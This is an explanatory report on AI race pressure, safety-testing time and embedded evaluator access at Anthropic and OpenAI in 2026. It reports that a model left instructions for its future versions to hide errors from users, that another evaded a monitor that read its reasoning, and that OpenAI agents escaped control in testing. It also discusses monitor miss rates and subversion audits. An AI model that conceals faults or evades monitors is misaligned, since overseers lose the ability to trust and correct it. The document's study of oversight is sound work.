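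METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old pace, just short of doubling it. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times the old pace, and if it is 3 times as fast, to 2.6 times. The available evidence is therefore not enough to tell whether AI by itself had doubled the pace by October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

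Outsiders cannot check the estimate closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The danger he describes is real, although the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead.

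Within a week of METR's report, Anthropic gave two answers about the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the second is about the company as a whole rather than Mythos 5.2. Someone who reviewed only that model before its release would have reached the more reassuring answer. METR's estimate also depended on models Anthropic had not released. The company's earlier figure, which left them out, was 1.7 times.

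For now, Anthropic bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is enough for the quick tests that outside evaluators now run before a release, but METR needed eleven weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up research at a single company.

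## Whether the pursuit of general intelligence adds to release pressure

Safety testing takes time, and a developer that hopes to reach general intelligence before anyone else may be reluctant to spend it. Companies that have never mentioned AGI also hurry products out, so the harder question is whether the aim makes the hurry worse. The case that it does runs as follows:

1. A developer believes it matters a great deal who reaches AGI first.
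2. Releases bring in the money, data and standing the developer needs to get there first.
3. Testing delays releases.
4. So the developer cuts testing.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. The premises give the developer a reason to cut testing, but other reasons may outweigh it, such as fear of a lawsuit or of losing customers after an accident.

People at the companies believe it matters who builds general intelligence first, but they disagree about who must not. In the sequel to his September essay, Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead of Chinese developers, but not to beat OpenAI by a week. Haste among American rivals makes sense only if each company wants to be first itself or trusts itself more than it trusts the others.

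Releases bring in money, and a good reputation helps bring in more. Fortune (2024) reported that many OpenAI staff thought o1, a model trained to reason before answering, was not ready when it came out in September 2024. Altman pushed to launch it to strengthen the company's reputation as a leader in AI.

But a developer can make progress towards AGI without releasing anything. Its researchers can use an unreleased model as soon as the company lets them, and serving customers uses chips that those researchers want. A company that cared only about reaching AGI first, and already had enough money, might release fewer models and keep the best for itself. The pressure would then be on the checks before internal use. The Hugging Face attack fits this version of the argument better than the original, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that drove it.

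Testing delays a release only if it has to wait for the finished model. Developers can test checkpoints while training continues, but they can't test the final safeguards until those exist, and if they find a serious flaw at that stage, they have to fix it and test again. Rushing is therefore most harmful in the last few weeks before release.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this worry into mathematical form. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. The model has five quantities:

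- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ measures how much skill matters. When it is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions.
- *s* is a team's level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

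Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with full precautions. If one team cuts its precautions by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth about 0.01 to it. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The team therefore gains overall from the cut, and the other team has the same reason to make one.

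They stop cutting when the gain from a further small cut, ε, equals its cost:

s × e × ε/μ = ε/n

This gives s = μ/(e × n), or 1/2 in the example. The chance of disaster is therefore 50%, even though both teams understand the danger perfectly. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had kept full precautions.

If enmity is only 0.5, a team gains 0.005 and loses 0.005 from its first cut to precautions, so neither team has a reason to make one and the risk is zero. In this model, the risk comes from how much each team would mind losing, and ambition alone adds none. Two developers who both wanted to build AGI, but would each be content for the other to succeed, would take full precautions.

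The most surprising result concerns what the teams know. Using the paper's formulas with μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions the most, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When all the capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.1 ahead has a 90% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

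Developers publish test scores when they launch a model, so they know a good deal about each other's capabilities. Secrecy is not necessarily a better policy, because Armstrong and colleagues note that it can hinder trust, and therefore agreements to take more care. Their result also concerns only knowledge of capability. If an outside evaluator confirmed that a rival was taking full precautions, without revealing how capable its AI systems were, developers would have information that the teams in the theoretical model never have.

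### Where real companies differ from the model

Real developers release one AI system after another, whereas the race in the model has a single finishing line. No developer dropped out when OpenAI announced an AGI era in September 2026. A company that loses one round can win the next, so a month's delay should hurt it less than the model implies. The exception would be a lead that nobody could ever close, which some people expect from recursive self-improvement. Believing that such a lead is possible probably adds more to the pressure on a developer than believing in AGI as such.

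In the model, a disaster is total and equally bad for every team. Real accidents so far have been partial and have hurt some companies more than others. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and faced a lawsuit, while its rivals could carry on. This gives a company an extra reason to be careful. But some of the harm from an accident falls on outsiders, and a company that doesn't pay for that harm has less reason to prevent it.

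The model also counts every precaution as lost speed, although some improve the product. Altman said the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would not have been good for users. When customers dislike the same behaviour that worries safety reviewers, commercial pressure helps the reviewers. It helps much less with rare catastrophes, because a customer can use an AI model for a year without learning that it would assist a terrorist.

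These differences make the model's percentages useless as forecasts, but they matter less for its account of the incentive. A developer can fear a disaster, know that its own haste makes one more likely, and still be worse off if it slows down alone.

### What has happened to testing time

The best-documented case of hurried testing is that of GPT-4o. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May 2024, and some of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. Three people told the Washington Post this anonymously, in a report the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

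OpenAI's safety tests took a week. A member of the company's preparedness team said that this was "just not the best way to do it" and that the company was rethinking its approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. Windows Central reported that an OpenAI spokesman admitted the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. Both accounts could be accurate if the team ran every test on its list. But when the launch date comes first, people will postpone it only for a very bad result.

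In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to test OpenAI's o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Later testers could reuse methods that GPT-4's testers had to invent, which probably explains some of the drop in testing time but is unlikely to explain all of it.

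Anthropic has felt similar pressure. According to a profile of Amodei on Readwise, the company was weighing safety concerns about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, only days before the model's release. At the time, Anthropic was rushing to keep up with competitors, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

The evidence from 2026 is less clear. Outside testers still had only days with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI took 27 days to release Astra after announcing that it could not rule out critical hacking ability, and used some of that time for more tests.

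Government action also affected several release dates. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Release dates in 2026 are therefore weaker evidence than those in 2024 of how long a company itself wanted to wait.

None of these accounts shows that AGI was the motive. GPT-4o was a product for ChatGPT, and the sources on o3 talked about competitors' releases. The story about o1 comes closest, since Altman wanted OpenAI to look like the leader in AI, but a company might want that reputation to increase sales.

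### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Two developers' safety policies take competition into account. One is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that, in the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

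In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the racing model behaves similarly when all capabilities are public, taking precautions that depend on the size of its lead.

Both rules have a respectable argument behind them. If a careless company already offers a dangerous ability, a careful company that withholds it may protect nobody. But several companies can reason this way at once. One developer with weak safeguards could lead OpenAI to relax its own, which could persuade the next company to do the same. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits each relaxation but doesn't prevent a series of them.

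The wording is weak evidence of motive. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival releases something, as one would expect from a company worried about losing customers. Anthropic's rule is about pausing development and depends on who is ahead. That fits better with a race to build powerful AI, although a company worried only about next year's sales might also refuse to stop developing its products.

### California's suit against OpenAI

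California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, blaming its haste for the Hugging Face attack. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

In the suit, California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California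 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The penalties alone would be tiny for OpenAI. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents that Bonta cites as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant. The orders and the profits matter far more. According to IBTimes UK, the 80 incidents are times OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents during testing, and nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

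OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out and defends what it has done since the attack. In the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman points to the technical and independent reports the company has published, its stronger safeguards, and its system for identifying when agents go against instructions.

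Even if the state won on both claims, that would only partly settle whether pursuing AGI adds to release pressure. A company could have the culture Bonta describes without caring about AGI, and the state could probably win without proving why OpenAI tested its models as it did. The attack happened during an internal evaluation, so the suit is more relevant to haste in research than to haste before release.

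### Whether money explains it

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers a simpler explanation: a handful of companies are racing for market share and investors' money. He notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has had two profitable quarters in a row. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that xAI raised $20 billion in a single round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Companies under such pressure would have reason to hurry even without AGI as a goal.

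This explanation covers most of the documented cases, including GPT-4o and o3. But it is hard to separate from the pursuit of AGI, because investors are partly paying for that pursuit. Karpf says Anthropic boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. A market that large makes sense only if AI can do a large share of the world's paid work, which is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. Without that prospect, Anthropic would be worth much less and would have less money for the race.

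Belief in AGI could also add to the pressure directly, by raising the cost of delay. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer $2 billion in sales. If the developer also thinks the delay makes a rival one percentage point more likely to reach AGI first, and values being first at $1 trillion, the belief adds another $10 billion, five times the lost sales. But if the developer's researchers can use the model during that month, the delay may hardly change who reaches AGI first, and the belief would add almost nothing. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much the developer's research relies on income from each release.

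### Whether belief in AGI makes developers more careful

Some developers say that taking AGI seriously has the opposite effect, because a company that expects its product to become very dangerous has more reason to test it. Amodei calls his version of this a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He claims that other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

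The recruiting story describes a plausible mechanism that doesn't depend on generosity from the other companies. The claim about lost revenue comes from the head of the company, so dates and sums would make it more persuasive. Amodei admits that being ahead lets Anthropic do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic's record supports him in part. It gave METR staff eleven weeks inside the company in 2026, and it was the first to commit to permanent outside evaluators. But it gave METR only about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it later dropped its pledge to pause. The short review and the dropped pledge don't show that Anthropic is insincere. In the racing model, both teams know exactly how dangerous a disaster would be and still cut their precautions. A company can therefore sincerely fear AI and still rush its testing, and the fear can even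 add to the rush if each company thinks the others would be more reckless.

### What insiders have said about the race

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

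By 28 July the letter had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The letter carries more weight than a complaint from junior staff because some of the people saying they could not slow down alone influence release decisions. The claim is also convenient for them, since it shifts responsibility from their own companies to the industry.

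Two of the signatories who added comments wrote directly about safety work. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen the pace of AI pressure laboratories to cut corners on safety. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, felt that competition forced all of them to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Neither named a model or a test, so their comments can't show how much testing was lost.

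The signatories also disagreed about what drives the race. Grace Atwood of Anthropic blamed commercial pressure, which she said leaves only momentary attention for safety. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race towards an "intelligence explosion" brought on by recursive self-improvement. His colleague Alex Zhao thought American laboratories could coordinate fairly easily and was much more worried about an arms race with China. The comments in akrolsmir's copy are good evidence that people inside the companies feel pressure to hurry, but they don't establish that AGI is the main cause.

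Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every company might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others decide. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

That September Amodei took up the letter's theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they do. He thinks an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace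 AI development* reports that he also wants more time to test and evaluate models. Amodei heads a leading developer, and he was in effect admitting that current schedules are too tight while his company was preparing to sell shares.

He also stood to gain, because a coordinated slowdown would hurt the leading companies less than slowing down alone, and it might help them stay in front. Karpf argues that Amodei's company is winning the race and that the industry should not regulate itself. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readings of the essay range from marketing before the share sale to a proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough. Self-interest explains the support of Amodei and Altman, whose companies lead, better than that of Elon Musk, whose company is behind, though Musk's three-word endorsement committed him to nothing.

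Amodei's essay and the employees' letter both support the claim that competition leaves too little time for safety, but they are not independent evidence, since he signed the letter. Amodei's own explanation for the time pressure is commercial, which counts slightly against the view that the pursuit of AGI is the main cause.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Better records of testing could distinguish between these explanations, because they make different predictions.

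| Explanation | When developers would cut testing most | How companies with no AGI aim would compare |
|---|---|---|
| Race to AGI | After a rival's research advance, including on models for internal use | They would test for longer |
| Ordinary competition | Before public releases, especially near a rival's launch or a share sale | They would cut testing just as much |
| Belief in AGI brings caution | Rarely, and least for the most capable models | They would test for less time |

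Comparing planned and actual testing days for each model, from the first near-final checkpoint to release, would be more useful than counting actual days alone. The count alone could mislead because automated tests get through more work in a day and a minor update needs less testing than a new model. A company that planned 30 days and took 12 has cut its testing time by 60%, while one that planned ten and took ten has cut nothing, even though it tested for less time. Researchers would also need to know when the company set the launch date, which tests it dropped, and which problems it had not fixed at release.

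Comparing companies would still be difficult, because there are only a few frontier developers and most of them say they want to build AGI or something like it. Changes within one company may be more informative. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft attached financial consequences to AGI until 27 April 2026, so researchers could compare OpenAI's testing before and after that date. They would have to account for other events that year, including the Hugging Face attack.

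The delays that officials imposed in 2026 offer another comparison. If OpenAI's testers used the extra weeks before the full release of GPT-5.6 to run tests they had previously left out, they had been short of time. If they moved straight on to the next model, the company probably thought it had tested enough. OpenAI would have records showing which happened, and some of them might become public if the court in California's suit orders the company to hand over documents about its testing.

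## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Unlike a court, evaluators can't order a company to hand over its records, so they have to negotiate for them. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer and use some of its internal systems. What the public learns from them depends on their access, expertise, independence and freedom to publish, which people often confuse. Access is what the evaluators can see and do, and expertise is the skill and time to make sense of it. Independence means the company can't sway their judgement, for instance by paying them or choosing who does the review. Freedom to publish means they can report a finding the company dislikes.

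Outside reviews can fall short in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute had the expertise to test GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards, but Transformer reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were short of time. They had six days on site over three visits, and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

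Evaluators have sometimes published criticism of the companies that gave them access. In a review dated 8 May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had relied on. METR had less freedom in its study of the agents inside four companies, because it could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

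Suppose ten evaluators review a company and three of them find a serious fault. If the company blocks those three reports, the public reads seven favourable ones and may never learn that the others exist. If the three evaluators can at least announce that the company blocked their reports, readers know that some are missing.

### What each grade of access is good for

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators need more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings and train it further, which allows stronger attacks. Casper and colleagues treat information about how the company built and tested the model as a separate kind of access.

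| Access to | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model, by asking it questions | That the model can do something, or did it in a test | Whether a failure reflects inability, weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance |
| Its written reasoning, and versions without safeguards | A better estimate of its abilities, and some cases where it recognised a test | Anything the model does not write down |
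| Its weights and internal activity | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities | How the model came to behave as it does |
| Checkpoints, training data, code and rewards | When a habit appeared, and whether training rewarded it | What happens when staff use the model |
| Logs of internal use, staff and internal messages | How the model and the company behave in ordinary work | Whatever nobody recorded or mentioned |

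An evaluator can have a deep kind of access without a shallower one. For example, METR's staff at Anthropic can use internal tools and talk to employees but cannot see the details of the models' architecture.

For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A reviewer can use such material to check whether the company's argument is coherent. It is less useful for finding out what the company left out, unless the reviewer can also search the company's systems.

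Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control. AVERI, an auditing organisation, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. In its founding framework, which sets out four levels of assurance, AVERI also argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI endorsed Illinois bill SB 315, which the governor has since signed, and MINT Research describes such access as becoming a legal obligation.

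### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, fearing that findings might reveal trade secrets. Days later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced fairly generous terms for METR. A Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, cites a person familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

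On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The table is based on that announcement, as quoted by thezvi, and on the evaluators' own accounts, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

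| Arrangement | Material and staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third tier: METR, six people | Internal systems much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and contact with staff; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them in public |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; evaluators can challenge redactions in public |
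| Anthropic, first tier: SecureBio | A narrow review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report | Anthropic has to approve it |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research, six people for four months | Relevant training code and data, checkpoints, and training attempts with their rewards; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
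| OpenAI: METR, two planned assessments | For the first, checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR can publish its findings |
| OpenAI: Transluce, six weeks | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents; approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
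| OpenAI: Goodfire | Model internals, including during training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

The OpenAI agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. According to Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, but welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

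Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI is covering computing, equipment and workspace. METR also does not take payment from developers for such work. Refusing money removes one form of influence, but OpenAI still chose the organisations and must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Goodfire's position is less clear. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire could still find serious problems, and OpenAI would have good reason to listen, but its work is weaker evidence for the public than a review meant for outsiders from the start.

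The most important limit on publication is that Transluce's public report can cover only released models, although Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. OpenAI never planned to release the model that drove the Hugging Face attack, so under these terms Transluce could not have published any findings about it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but the public would not know what it had been told to fix.

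Redactions can remove a great deal even under better terms. Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture from METR's reports. METR published its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research weeks after the October announcement, and Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Evidence about the pace of research doesn't obviously belong in any of those categories, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* presents them only as examples. METR had also begun the study in August, so earlier terms may have applied.

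Even with unlimited access, evaluators would have too much to read. Six people working full time for four months have about 4,100 hours, enough to read about 50,000 transcripts at five minutes each. Anthropic's search for incidents like the Hugging Face attack covered about 481 million. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Another difference is that a bank cannot turn its examiners away, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement.

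### Evidence for Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment, an example of what evaluators would do with deeper access, is to test four claims about subversion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes subversion as a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. OpenAI has already found similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

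To test the claim that training did not encourage subversion, Apollo needs the training tasks, the code that scores them, and records of the model's attempts, including its reasoning and the rewards it received. It could then compare the rewards for attempts in which the model hid a mistake with those for honest attempts at the same task. If the model earned an average reward of 0.8 for concealing a failure and 0.3 for admitting one, training encouraged concealment, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended it. Apollo would also have to read the scoring code, because it might reward a trick the model had not yet tried.

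A random sample of attempts can miss rare subversion. Suppose a training run contains ten million attempts and Apollo reads 100,000 of them, chosen at random, without finding any subversion. By the 3/n rule, there could still be about 300 cases in the run. Checkpoints would help Apollo see whether the model changed during training. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models can increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning proceeds.

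Apollo can run its own tests on the models to check the claim that strong evaluations do not bring out subversion, but it would still need the training data to check that the models had not practised similar tests. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this point about tests of whether a model resists being shut down, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

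OpenAI's claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use is the hardest to confirm, because a single genuine case would refute it. To support it, Apollo needs complete logs and an estimate of how many attempts the monitors miss. Apollo could make that estimate by planting 100 realistic fake attempts in the logs. If the monitors caught 60, a real attempt would have had a 40% chance of passing unnoticed, so an absence of alerts would be only modest reassurance. Three independent attempts would all have passed unnoticed about 6% of the time (0.4³). UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, so Apollo could at most confirm the claim for those.

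Finally, OpenAI claims that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. To test this claim, Apollo needs the models' raw reasoning, the monitors, and test models that researchers have instructed or trained to subvert their controls, so that it knows when there is something to detect. If a model can plan subversion without writing anything suspicious, clean tests and logs are much less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra has already sometimes evaded a monitor after learning that the monitor would read its reasoning.

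### The dispute over one training run

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, Apollo publicly complained about its access. On 4 December TechCrunch reported a social media post by Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research. Meinke wrote that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that outside experts told TechCrunch this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's models do what their developers intend.

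Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Chen said that evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He confirmed that he meant the reinforcement learning run that had used the most computing power at OpenAI.

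Both descriptions could be true, because a company's largest reinforcement learning run is important to examine but is still one part of one model's training. According to El Badil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an OpenAI employee put the company's case more strongly, saying that this part was the full training trajectory of a frontier model he called "GPT-Next". His claim would contradict Meinke's "one part" if it covered everything from pre-training onwards, but not if it covered only the reinforcement learning stage.

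The two sides may also be talking about different periods. Chen spoke of initial access, while Meinke said OpenAI was applying the one-run limit to the whole assessment. Apollo planned to work in two stages and publish a report on each, the first on training incentives and the second on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Limiting the first stage to one run would be reasonable if the second covered more. With records from that run alone, Apollo could examine the run's training incentives and test its checkpoints, but it could say very little about whether other models had attempted subversion while staff were using them.

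OpenAI's own announcement supports Apollo on one point, because the company had promised access in the first stage to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", which suggests more than one model. However, neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and Meinke has an interest in pressuring OpenAI during a negotiation. OpenAI has not explained which part of his statement it considers wrong.

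Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety organisation, sided with Apollo. In a memo that Infobae describes, its researchers said the access was less than OpenAI had announced and insufficient for the four claims. They predicted that Apollo would probably have to report an inconclusive result. Such a report would still be useful if it explained which evidence was missing. Readers might take "Apollo found no subversion" to mean that there was none, when Apollo had seen only one run.

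### What employees can tell evaluators

Evaluators can learn from logs and code only what they think to look for. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that only two of the four organisations at OpenAI seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. For example, an evaluator reading staff conversations before the Hugging Face attack might have told the people leading OpenAI's response that another team had already noticed the message board.

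Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved, and it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

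Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that OpenAI ignored a monitor's warning to meet a deadline. Apollo could publish this if it found the warning in the logs. Without the logs or OpenAI's confirmation, it could tell the public only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it works badly for decisions that people made in conversation and didn't record.

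OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the end of September makes candid interviews harder. The researchers say the way OpenAI handled it has left former colleagues afraid to speak, while OpenAI says the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Both accounts could be partly right, because the same document may contain a trade secret and evidence of a safety problem. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably say less to an outsider, especially if the parties must keep a record of formal conversations, as Infobae reports.

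METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. That would be better than approving more employees. OpenAI could still forbid staff to reveal particular secrets, but it would not know who had told the evaluators that a safety test had gone badly.

### The companies' reasons for limits

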